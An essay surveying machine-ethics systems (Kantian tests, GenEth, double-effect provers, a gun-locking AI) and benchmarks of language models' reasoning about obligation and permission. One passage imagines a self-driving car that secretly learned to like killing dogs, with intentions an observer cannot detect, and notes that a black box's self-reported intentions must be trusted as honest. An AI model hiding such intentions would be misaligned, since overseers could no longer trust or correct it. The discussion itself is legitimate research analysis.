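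### A Kantian test for rules of action

The hospital robots follow a code that comes from outside. A more ambitious idea is to have a machine derive its duties from a single principle, such as Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that they could also will to be a universal law. A computer could apparently run this test, since it involves generalising a rule and checking the result for contradictions.

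Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three versions of Kant's test for maxims. The first requires only consistency, and the machine deduces what to do from the facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning, whose conclusions can be withdrawn when exceptions come up. The third asks whether a new maxim fits coherently with those the machine already accepts, much as a person revises a set of beliefs.

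Kant's own example of a false promise shows why the first version is too simple. Someone borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing they never will. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and making them would become pointless. This argument needs the commonsense premise that people stop believing promises that others regularly break, because "everyone makes false promises" is not a contradiction in itself.

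The test may also forbid too little. *Deontological Machine Ethics* raises the possibility that a consistency test rules out only maxims that are obviously contradictory. For example, every hospital could follow the rule "delay expensive pain relief when the hospital is short of money" without contradiction, so the test would permit what J* requires of R2.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), a review of the field, notes that Powers's three versions remained abstract and that nobody proposed an implementation of them. Others have formalised parts of Kant's ethics. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer set programming to model rules about lying, including Benjamin Constant's objection that a strict duty of truthfulness would apply even towards a murderer looking for a victim. More recently, Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson have proposed giving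 machines a version of Kantian ethics in deontic logic. As McDonald (2022) explains in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, their proposal combines universalisation with a principle of autonomy.

### Learning which duty takes priority

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless another moral consideration outweighs it. This fits ordinary moral thinking better than a single principle does, but it leaves open how to decide which duty is stronger. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns how to decide this from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

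GenEth represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. For each case, the program subtracts the numbers for the action the ethicists judge worse from those for the action they judge better. It then learns how large these differences must be for one action to be preferable to another. It starts with a principle so general that every action is preferable to every other, and tightens it until the principle matches all the ethicists' verdicts and none of their opposites. This technique, inductive logic programming, produces explicit logical rules, so people can read what the program has learned and trace each part back to the cases behind it.

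GenEth's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicists think the car should not interfere. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy. In another, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over is two points better for staying in lane and two points worse for autonomy. From these cases, GenEth learns that an action is preferable if it is at least one point better for staying in lane, or if it is no more than one point worse on either duty.

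Two more cases, involving a rush to hospital and a bale of hay on the road, make the principle sensitive to collisions and to harm. This four-case principle can be checked against another case on the Andersons' list using the published numbers. A person is in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out. The ethicists want the car to take over, but the principle ranks leaving the driver in charge higher. Compared with taking over, leaving the driver in charge scores the same on staying in lane, two points better on autonomy and two points worse on preventing harm, and at this stage the principle allows a loss of up to three points on harm.

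Entering the new case makes the program revise the principle, and Anderson and Anderson describe its verdicts on untested cases as provisional. But the principle had matched every verdict it learned from and still gave the wrong one when a person's life was at stake, so the method's reliability depends on whether the ethicists think of the right cases.

GenEth is better at exposing inconsistency, which it checks for between cases instead of formulas. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to change a verdict, add a morally relevant feature they had left out, or use a finer scale.

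The Andersons had already used the same kind of learning in medicine. Their system MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. It learned that a health-care worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Another system, EthEl, applied that principle to reminding patients to take their medication.

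### Combining written and learned rules

Dyoub and colleagues combine learning with rules that people write in advance. They use answer set programming for the reasoning because it handles exceptions well, and moral rules usually have them. They use inductive logic programming to learn the missing rules.

The test case is a customer service chatbot. Companies' codes of conduct require principles such as honesty and confidentiality, but lack intermediate rules connecting them to particular replies. For example, a code might require honesty without specifying whether the chatbot must mention a cheaper product. A trainer therefore gives the system descriptions of situations, each with an ethical evaluation. The system generalises rules from these examples and adds them to its knowledge base.

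Dyoub and colleagues think that experts could hardly write detailed rules for every situation, so a machine has to learn some of them. They emphasise that inductive logic programming works with few examples, which matters in ethics because few cases have agreed answers. But the pedestrian case shows that a few examples can produce a clear rule that is wrong. Dyoub and colleagues want competent judges or ethicists to approve any rule a machine learns.

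### Automating the doctrine of double effect

Some moral principles depend on what a person intends as well as on what happens. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects, is one of them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as a set of conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
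- The good it does exceeds the harm by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would prefer not to have to act.

They leave the last condition out of their formal version, because it would require reasoning about what the agent would want in other circumstances.

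They test the rest on two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, a switch can send it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push someone in front of it. To find out whether the death is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions the person who dies and checks whether the other two still survive. The switch still saves them when nobody is on the other track, so the death is a side effect and the program permits using the switch. The program rejects the push because the trolley keeps going if there is nobody to push, which makes the death a means.

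The two cases take 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating each takes roughly a second or less, and checking the conditions for both adds about one more second. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect". Their premises also include the obligation to save the two people, which they would have liked the program to derive from something more basic.

Reasoning about intentions and knowledge requires a special prover. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. A prover that treats "knows" like any other predicate will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe the group's prover, ShadowProver, in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*. ShadowProver replaces each statement about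 knowledge, belief or duty with a single symbol before it calls an ordinary prover, then applies separate rules for these notions and repeats the process. They also discuss an extension of the doctrine of double effect that allows self-sacrifice. An agent may use a bad effect as a means to a good one if it knows that the bad effect falls only on itself, so someone could jump in front of the trolley but not push another person.

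A larger difficulty is finding out what a machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog and assign the same values to the possible outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car's action satisfies the doctrine, but an observer who sees just their behaviour and values cannot tell them apart.

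The formal condition on bad intentions is also weak, because it requires only that the prover *cannot* derive an intention to cause harm. The second car passes if nobody has recorded that it likes killing dogs. A missing proof therefore counts in an action's favour, the opposite of the 2006 method. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord partly address this by requiring access to the system's intentions at all times.

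*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the doctrine to an AI that can lock guns. In one simulation, the AI proves that an attacker must not shoot, finds no justification under the doctrine, and locks the gun. In the other, it lets police kill the attacker to save four officers. ShadowProver takes less than a second to prove that the gun must lock in the first simulation, and three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock in the second.

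### Who chooses, where the facts come from and how far it scales

These demonstrations show that programs can derive sensible verdicts from small sets of duties and facts written by hand, but not how such a system would perform in a working hospital or on a road. Critics ask who chooses the ethical code, how facts get into the logic, and what happens as the problems grow.

Bringsjord and colleagues (2006) were neutral about which ethical code a machine should follow. They left the choice to human overseers, who may mix theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. This makes the method widely usable, but it doesn't prevent a hospital from choosing J*. The gun paper is less neutral. It argues that machines should be ethically and not just legally correct, partly because they should behave well even where local law departs widely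 from standard Western ethical theories. Someone then has to decide which of those theories should override the law.

Anderson and Anderson would leave the choice to a consensus of ethicists, and would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. That is plausible for many everyday tasks, but a car or a hospital robot cannot always postpone a disputed decision. If R2 stops acting while humans deliberate, the patient goes without pain relief.

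The problem of facts seems to me the most serious of the three.

In every demonstration, people supply the facts in the form the logic needs. The gun simulations take the attacker's intentions as given. Bringsjord and his co-authors answer the objection that some guns would not contain the AI by saying that systems elsewhere in a city full of sensors could detect the attackers on their way. They do not explain how a sensor reading becomes a formula about someone's intention. Even a careful human coder can leave something out. For example, in the Andersons' pedestrian case, both options score zero for preventing a collision, although the car is about to hit somebody.

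Scaling these systems involves a trade-off between what a logic can express and how quickly a prover can work with it. Hyper is guaranteed to reach an answer for any set of SDL formulas, but SDL cannot express "every patient" or "some robot". Even Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans, needs a richer logic, and the 2006 paper gives a formula for it without running it. In logics this rich, no procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows.

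Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a realistic application would need at most about four million formulas, and thought that provers could already handle that many fast enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that software verification works in practice despite the same theoretical limit, and suggest reusing common proof patterns. These replies are reasonable, but the trolley cases have fewer than forty formulas each, so they provide little evidence about how provers would perform with millions.

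### What language models changed

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future, so people could not give a robot Asimov's laws in English and tell it to obey them. This was a main reason for translating ethical codes into logic by hand.

Language models have removed that obstacle, since a user can now type a code of conduct in English, describe a situation and ask what the code requires. Models can also help translate the code into logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), for instance, combines language models with a choice of logics and draws on LogiKEy, a framework for experimenting with deontic logics on a computer. Users can also enter the facts of a case as ordinary text, which makes it easier to get them into the logic. Mistakes in translation still matter, because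 a valid proof from a mistranslated code establishes nothing about the original.

The Rensselaer group had doubts about machine learning well before this. A 2018 chapter by Bringsjord and three co-authors argues that machine-learning machines do not really learn. The group is more open to machine learning in the gun paper, saying it would be "thrilled" if statistical learning could be combined with explicit ethical principles that people can inspect and verify. A language model that simply answers a question about duties does not meet this condition, because its answer, even with an explanation, is not a proof.

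Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also held that nobody could verify whether a complete black box complies with double effect. One could ask the system to state its intentions, but would then have to trust that the answer was honest. Trust in a language model used on its own therefore has to come largely from what Bringsjord and colleagues called the inductive approach, in which people give the model test cases, as Ozeki and colleagues did, and see how often it is right.

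## Tests of basic inferences about obligation and permission

Ozeki and colleagues wrote test items for language models that include inferences on which SDL and ordinary intuition disagree. SDL allows the step from "you must post the letter" to "you must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong to almost everyone, but not the step from "you may have cake or fruit" to "you may have cake", which sounds fine. Anyone marking a model's answers has to choose between the two standards, and the choice greatly affects the scores.

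### Ross's paradox and free choice permission

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, published the letter example in 1941. Its inference pattern is OA ⇒ O(A∨B), where ⇒ means "therefore" and ∨ means "or". The pattern is valid in SDL because, in SDL, whatever follows from the content of a duty is also a duty.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, but it does not imply permission to burn it. Burning the letter would satisfy the derived duty but violate the original one, which remains in force.

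Free choice permission, which the philosopher Hans Kamp discussed in 1973, is the pattern P(A∨B) ⇒ PA. In SDL, "you may have cake or fruit" is true if you have only fruit in some ideal world, so it doesn't follow that you may have cake. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024), a study of how language models handle "or", describes free choice as arising with possibility in general. For example, "it might be raining or snowing" suggests that it might be raining.

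Simply adding free choice to SDL would be disastrous:

1. P(A), a premise.
2. P(A∨B), from line 1, because A∨B is true in any world where A is.
3. P(B), from line 2 by free choice.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), if A is permitted, then "A or B" is permitted for any B. Under the free choice principle, permission to do A or B implies permission to do each. Adding this principle to SDL would therefore make everything permitted if anything is. Since something is always permitted in SDL, and an act is obligatory only when omitting it is not permitted, nothing would be obligatory.

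One solution is to change the meaning of permission, so that PA requires *every* way of doing A to be acceptable. Permission to have cake or fruit then implies permission to have cake, and line 2 no longer follows, because permission to sing doesn't make every way of singing or dancing acceptable. But permission to have cake now also implies permission to have cake without paying for it. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes that permission to choose between options should imply permission for a single option only if that option is not forbidden. If a doctor has forbidden cake, "you may have cake or fruit" then doesn't imply that you may have cake.

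The other kind of explanation is pragmatic. It keeps the logic unchanged and appeals to how people interpret a speaker. In a simple version, the hearer considers what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who wanted to permit only cake would have said "you may have cake", and one who wanted to permit only fruit would have said "you may have fruit". Since the speaker said neither, the hearer concludes that each is allowed.

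Negated sentences favour the pragmatic view. "You may not have cake or fruit" normally rules out both. If "you may have cake or fruit" literally meant that each is permitted, its negation should mean only that at least one is not permitted. Inferences that depend on a speaker's choice of words tend to disappear under negation, so a pragmatic account predicts that both are prohibited.

The same idea helps with Ross's paradox, in which "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it." The conclusion is true but misleading, because it falsely suggests that either will do. A logician who thinks the conclusion is false has to give up the principle behind the inference, but we need the same principle to get from a duty to return a book and pay a fine to a duty to pay the fine. Chellas's weaker logic keeps this principle, so moving to it does not help.

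Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* that there is still no agreed account of free choice. Assigning a gold label to either pattern therefore means taking a side in an open dispute.

### The 2025 test

The first tests of this kind, in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), covered a wide range of inferences with "if", "must" and "might" that philosophers and linguists had discussed. The modal items concerned what is certain or possible given the evidence, which logicians call epistemic modality, rather than duties. The models showed gaps in basic reasoning.

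Ozeki and colleagues extended this work to obligation and permission in 2025. Their deontic task has eleven inference patterns. Five are valid steps between corners of the deontic square, such as "not required, so permitted not to", and three are invalid steps, such as "permitted, so required". The other three are Ross's inference, free choice, and the converse of free choice, PA ⇒ P(A∨B), as in "you may learn to sing, so you may learn to sing or dance".

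Eight of the patterns also have an epistemic version, with "certain" in place of "obligatory" and "possible" in place of "permitted". Comparing the two versions can test whether models make more errors about duties than about knowledge when the form of the argument is the same.

Each pattern has three kinds of content. Congruent items fit common sense ("it is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), incongruent items contradict it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children"), and nonsense items use invented words ("it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). The researchers wrote templates, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fill in the words, and corrected the results by hand. Each combination of pattern and content has 20 items, except that Ross's inference has no congruent items, for a total of 640 problems about duties and 480 about knowledge.

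They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each model answered once with each of three types of prompt: zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought. All five are now old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o had the best results on duties, with 84.2% zero-shot and 97.0% few-shot. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 78.8% to 94.1% with examples, but Phi-4 got slightly worse. Writing out the reasoning made little difference. GPT-4o scored 85.3% with it, and the scores of GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 fell.

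### What the gold labels reward

The labels follow intuition on the three patterns that involve "or", so a model gains marks for accepting free choice and loses them for accepting its converse or Ross's inference. The prompt doesn't specify which standard to use when judging whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

GPT-4o made 101 zero-shot errors in the deontic task, 56 of them on these three patterns. If all the labels had followed SDL, GPT-4o would have scored 76.7% instead of 84.2%. It scored 90.6% on the eight patterns where the labels agree with SDL.

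One of the solved examples in the few-shot prompt was about mailing or burning a letter, with the answer that the conclusion does not follow. Given these examples, GPT-4o got every item on the three "or" patterns right, which accounted for 56 of the 82 extra correct answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from GPT-4o learning how the researchers wanted it to treat "or". Ozeki and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement is superficial pattern matching.

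The "or" patterns also affect the comparison between duties and knowledge, because they have no epistemic versions. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that models find the deontic task harder in the zero-shot setting. Restricting the comparison to the eight patterns that both domains share removes most of the difference (zero-shot accuracy in %):

| Model | Duties, all 11 patterns | Duties, 8 shared patterns | Knowledge, same 8 patterns |
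|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 92.1 |

Only Phi-4 is still much worse at reasoning about duties. GPT-4o mini is slightly better at it.

In the "or" patterns, some models accept both free choice and its converse, a problem that doesn't depend on the choice of labels. The team had published an earlier version of the study in Japanese, where the lead author's name appears as 小関. That version, *大規模言語モデルの規範的推論能力の評価* (小関, 安東 and colleagues, 2025), tested eight models, four of which also appear in the English paper. Llama 3.3 70B accepted both free choice and its converse every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted free choice every time and its converse 97% of the time. Together, the two inferences produce the derivation above, leading from "you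 may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance" and then to "you may dance", or to permission for anything else.

A defender of these models could reply that each answer may be reasonable on its own, because "or" carries an extra suggestion in a premise but is read literally in a conclusion. But anyone who relied on both answers could infer permission to do anything. After seeing examples, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B always accepted free choice and always rejected the converse, which is consistent but differs from SDL.

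The English paper's appendix swaps the zero-shot scores for free choice and its converse for the four shared models. Its main text matches the Japanese tables, and the swap does not affect totals that include both patterns.

### "Obligatory, so permitted"

The finding that Ozeki and colleagues emphasise most concerns the inference from OA to PA. Models often reject it while accepting its contrapositive, "not permitted, so not obligatory". This is the kind of unequal treatment that formal normative consistency rules out. The figures are acceptance rates in %:

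| Model | Obligatory, so permitted (zero-shot) | Contrapositive (zero-shot) | Obligatory, so permitted (few-shot) | Contrapositive (few-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 100 | 81.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.3 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 86.7 | 15.0 | 96.7 |
| Phi-4 | 68.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 98.3 |

All five models show the gap, but the wording of the items explains part of it. The templates express permission as "permissible", "acceptable", "permitted", "allowed" or "can choose to", and the last of these does not mean PA. If you can choose to do something, you can normally also choose not to, which makes the act indifferent in von Wright's sense, and an obligatory act is never indifferent. So a model that rejects the inference from "you must take care of your health" to "you can choose to take care of your health"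 interprets the English correctly, and the gold label is wrong. GPT-4o's written reasoning on that item gave the same explanation, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistency often comes from how the problem expresses permission.

If the five wordings are spread evenly, 12 of the 60 items use "can choose to". With examples, GPT-4o rejected 11 items and Llama 3.3 70B rejected 12, so this phrase could account for all their errors. Zero-shot, GPT-4o rejected 26, so at least 14 of those rejections would have another cause. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 51 even after seeing a solved example of the pattern, which is more than any plausible number of "can choose to" items.

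Another explanation is how people use "may" in conversation. "You may take the train" suggests that you are also free not to take it, since a speaker who thought you had to would have said so. Like free choice, this suggestion disappears under negation, so "you may not take the train" is a plain prohibition. Someone could therefore read "permitted" as "optional" in the first inference and as "not forbidden" in the second. They could then reject the first and accept the second without contradiction, because the two inferences are contrapositives only if "permitted" means the same thing in both.

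The results on the epistemic items suggest that this explanation is incomplete. "It might rain" suggests that it might not, just as "you may" suggests that you need not. Yet GPT-4o accepted "certain, so possible" in 91.7% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 accepted it even more often. All three models did worse on the contrapositive, "not possible, so not certain", scoring between 60% and 75%. The asymmetry therefore reverses between deontic and epistemic vocabulary, and the models don't seem to apply a single rule about necessity and possibility in either domain.

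The two sets of deontic items are also not matched pairs. One example concerns taking care of your health and the other concerns lying in court. This is hard to avoid when the items must agree with common sense, because people don't regard the same act as both obligatory and forbidden. The study therefore compares acceptance rates for different sentences, whereas Gu and Chen reworded the same question. A cleaner experiment would use the same act in both directions and express permission as "not forbidden" throughout.

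GPT-4o also often failed to accept the step between "not permitted" and "obligatory not to". This failure gets less attention in the paper but is harder to excuse, because the two phrases occupy the same corner of the deontic square and are equivalent by definition. The model accepted the step in 71.7% of cases zero-shot, but in only 31.7% when it reasoned step by step, and in none of the 20 incongruent cases. Its chain-of-thought score on the epistemic version was 88.3%. The wording may again partly explain the failure, as "not acceptable" sounds milder than "mandatory not to". But the answers also changed sharply with the content, although the logical form stayed the same.

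### Content effects

People tend to accept inferences whose conclusions they believe and reject the others, regardless of validity. Psychologists call this a content effect, and earlier studies had found it in language models. Ozeki and colleagues report that most models did best on congruent items in the deontic task. They report one exception, Phi-4, which scored 88.0% on incongruent items and 75.9% on congruent ones.

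The exception is a mistake in the table, which swaps Phi-4's two scores. The paper's own pattern-by-pattern scores for Phi-4 average 88.0% for congruent items and 75.9% for incongruent ones. With this corrected, all five models did better when the content fitted common sense, as did all eight models in 小関 and colleagues' version.

The effect is smaller than these averages suggest because the congruent set contains no Ross items, and most models had difficulty with Ross's inference. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on congruent items and 72.3% on incongruent ones. Without the three "or" patterns, its scores were 96.3% and 86.3%. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 5 to 22 points with these patterns and from 2 to 10 points without them. GPT-4o mini's remaining 2-point gap amounts to three answers out of 160.

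GPT-4o also showed only half of the human pattern. On the valid steps around the deontic square, it rejected more conclusions when they were unbelievable. It made no errors on the three invalid steps, so believable content never led it to accept an invalid argument.

When a conclusion is about duties, "unbelievable" usually means morally objectionable. A model that declines to conclude "it is mandatory not to care for your children" may be avoiding an offensive sentence rather than misjudging the inference, and its one-word answer doesn't show which. But people need to know what follows from rules they dislike. A lawyer asking what a bad statute requires would be poorly served by a model whose answer depended on whether the requirements were objectionable.

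### Syllogisms about duties

The other half of the 2025 study uses arguments with two premises. The first premise states a rule, either about a whole group ("all first-year students are required to submit assignments") or as a conditional ("if Mia is a first-year student, then she must submit assignments"). There are four patterns for each kind of rule:

| Pattern | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
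|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Mia is a first-year student. | She must submit assignments. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Mia is not required to submit assignments. | She is not a first-year student. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | Mia must submit assignments. | She is a first-year student. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | Mia is not a first-year student. | She is not required to submit assignments. | No |

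Modus ponens with a conditional rule is factual detachment. The models almost always accepted it, with zero-shot scores of 98% or 100%. The dyadic logic that ranks worlds does not allow this step, so the gold label again depends on the choice of logic. None of these items involves a broken duty, so they don't test how a model handles a conflict between factual detachment and another principle, as in Chisholm's story.

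GPT-4o scored 78.3% on these problems zero-shot, 92.3% with examples and 85.9% with chain-of-thought. Ozeki and colleagues found that models had most trouble with problems containing negation, especially denying the antecedent. This error is also natural in conversation, because "If you want to drive, you must have a licence" is easily heard as "*only* if you want to drive", which would make the conclusion follow. The gold labels mark this inference as invalid, although they mark free choice inferences as valid, and those also depend on what a sentence suggests.

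The published tables for this task contain several errors. The overall scores for the two Llama models are identical in all six columns. The smaller model's zero-shot score on duties, 56.3%, matches its breakdown by content type, but the larger model's breakdown gives about 71.0%, so someone evidently copied the smaller model's row into the larger model's. The paper's conclusion that examples made both Llama models worse at syllogisms depends on this copied row. In the detailed results for duties, the larger model scored at least as well with examples as without them on every pattern listed.

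Those detailed results also list identical numbers for affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, for every model and every prompt. That can't be right, so one set must be missing. GPT-4o's overall zero-shot score implies that it scored about 47.5% on the missing set, which fits the paper's claim that denying the antecedent was the hardest pattern.

In the zero-shot setting, GPT-4o did much better on problems about duties (deontic) than on problems about knowledge (epistemic), where it scored 62.9%. Ozeki and colleagues connect this with the well-known psychological finding that people reason better about social rules than about abstract matters. But some of the epistemic gold labels are questionable. Suppose an expedition is certain to make an important discovery if it finds some ruins, but it is *not* certain to make one. By modus tollens, it will not find the ruins. Yet the second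 premise may be true only because nobody knows yet whether it will find them. GPT-4o accepted this pattern in 36.7% of the epistemic cases and 91.7% of the deontic ones, and the lower rate may reflect good judgment.

### Reasoning models

Ozeki and colleagues' October 2026 follow-up addresses the problem of mixed standards by giving each item two labels. One shows whether the inference is valid in standard logic, and the other shows whether people would accept it in everyday life. The 200 items cover ten patterns, and models can answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

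The study compares three ordinary models with four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models are two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba and an Olmo model from the Allen Institute for AI. All are open-weight models from 2025, so they are not the strongest systems available now.

Three of the patterns concern duties and have labels that disagree. The third, "you may, so you may also not", is the conversational suggestion discussed above. The table shows how often the models gave the everyday answer, in %:

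| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, chain-of-thought | Ordinary models, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's inference | No | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Free choice | Yes | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| You may, so you may also not | Yes | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |

When ordinary models answer directly, they combine the two standards much as the 2025 models did. They nearly always accept both free choice, which is invalid in SDL, and Ross's inference, which is valid in it. The reasoning models also usually follow SDL on Ross's inference, and they follow it much more closely than the ordinary models do on the other two patterns. They made no mistakes on the patterns where logic and intuition agree.

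The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. An ordinary Qwen3 model was asked whether "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. It cited the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", but rejected the inference because the premise does nothing to make incineration acceptable. The reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted a strange conditional about the Eiffel Tower after translating it into symbols and applying the truth-table definition of "if". These examples are only suggestive, because two annotators often disagreed when they tried to classify such explanations as formal or everyday.

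Instructions can change which standard a model uses. Across the six patterns where the formal and everyday labels disagree, three of which are not about duties, the larger gpt-oss model gave the formal answer 84% of the time and the everyday answer 9% of the time. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, the formal share rose to 97%. When the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, the model gave 48% formal answers and 49% everyday ones. The Olmo and Qwen3 reasoning models were more flexible, giving the everyday answer about three times out of four when asked to.

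Ozeki and colleagues judge models mainly by everyday acceptability and conclude that reasoning models are unreliable everyday reasoners. That is fair if the model's job is to interpret what a speaker means. For example, a tenant who reads "you may pay by card or bank transfer" needs to be told that paying by card is fine. But the conclusion also depends on everyday labels that came from experts in logic, and the team says these still need to be tested against large-scale human judgments. The reasoning models are arguably better at formal consistency, because they come closer to following a single logic and are less likely to accept both halves of an argument that makes everything permitted.

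The follow-up does not test "obligatory, so permitted", so it is unknown whether reasoning models share the inconsistency from 2025. They may do better, because the inference looks wrong to anyone who takes "permitted" to mean "optional", and reasoning models rarely read the word that way, as their 16.3% on the last pattern shows.

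## How wording and subject matter change answers about duties

The models that Ozeki and colleagues tested sometimes changed their verdict on an inference when only its content changed. Of two other experiments, one varies the kind of rule in a card puzzle that psychologists have studied since the 1960s, and the other inserts a single word, such as "must", into ordinary sentences.

### Four cards and a rule

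The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so both need turning. The K and the 4 cannot break the rule, because it allows any number behind a consonant and any letter behind an even number. For any rule of the form "if P, then Q", only the P card and the not-Q card can reveal a violation.

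Of the first 128 students who tried the task, five got it right. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, 46% chose the A and the 4, and 33% chose the A alone. Mathematical training helps, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians scored below 50%. *From is to ought, and back* explains that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater read the rule as a claim about probability, which may make choosing the 4 reasonable rather than a mistake.

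People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone under 21 is not allowed to drink beer. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) gives a success rate of 75% for this version, against less than 25% for letters and numbers. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that people do just as well with exchanges they have never heard of, such as cassava root in return for a facial tattoo. Everyday descriptive rules, such as one about what someone drinks with cereal, remain hard.

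Psychologists disagree about whether the advantage extends to duties in general. Cosmides and her co-authors think that people evolved an ability to detect cheats, who deliberately take a benefit without meeting its conditions. In their experiments, people looked for violations of rules about duties only when a violation was likely to expose a cheat.

A simpler difference is the task itself. In the version with letters and numbers, the solver has to decide whether the rule is *true*, and must realise that this means looking for counterexamples. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking rule but does not make it false. Solvers of the beer version are asked whether anyone is *breaking* the rule, so they look for violations from the start.

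#### The selection task in deontic logic

Furbach and Schon translate the task into SDL so that the prover Hyper can solve it. They write the rule as P → OQ, meaning that if there is a vowel, there ought to be an even number. For the A card, the prover derives a duty, so the card has to be turned to check whether it meets that duty. For the 7 card, the prover derives nothing useful, because the contrapositive of P → OQ is ¬OQ → ¬P, which starts from the absence of a duty rather than from an odd number.

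They fix this by adding a second norm, ¬Q → O¬P, which they call the pseudo-contrapositive. Under this norm, if the number is odd, the letter ought to be a consonant, so the 7 needs turning too. This gives the right cards, but the added norm can be absurd if taken literally. For example, the rule "if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door" yields "if the guard does not unlock the door, it ought not to be sunny".

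The original rule is enough, without imposing duties on things like the weather, if one asks which hidden sides would violate it. If there is a vowel behind the 7, OQ and ¬Q are both true, which is how SDL describes a broken duty. A consonant would not violate the rule, so the 7 needs turning to see which it is.

### Nine models and 160 rules

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave the selection task to nine open-weight models. Half of the 160 problems state a duty, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The other half state a descriptive rule, such as that any card with a multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on its other side. The researchers wrote 20 rules of each kind, then made three more versions of each rule by negating its first part, its second part or both.

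They left out permissions because nobody can violate one. If a visitor is *allowed* to enter when the lamp is on, neither entering nor staying out breaks the rule, so no card needs turning.

An answer counts as correct only if it contains both of the right cards and no others. Someone who picked two cards at random would succeed one time in six. The table gives accuracy in % for zero-shot prompts, with the descriptive scores worked out from the published differences:

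| Model | Duties | Descriptive rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8 | 60.0 | 38.8 |
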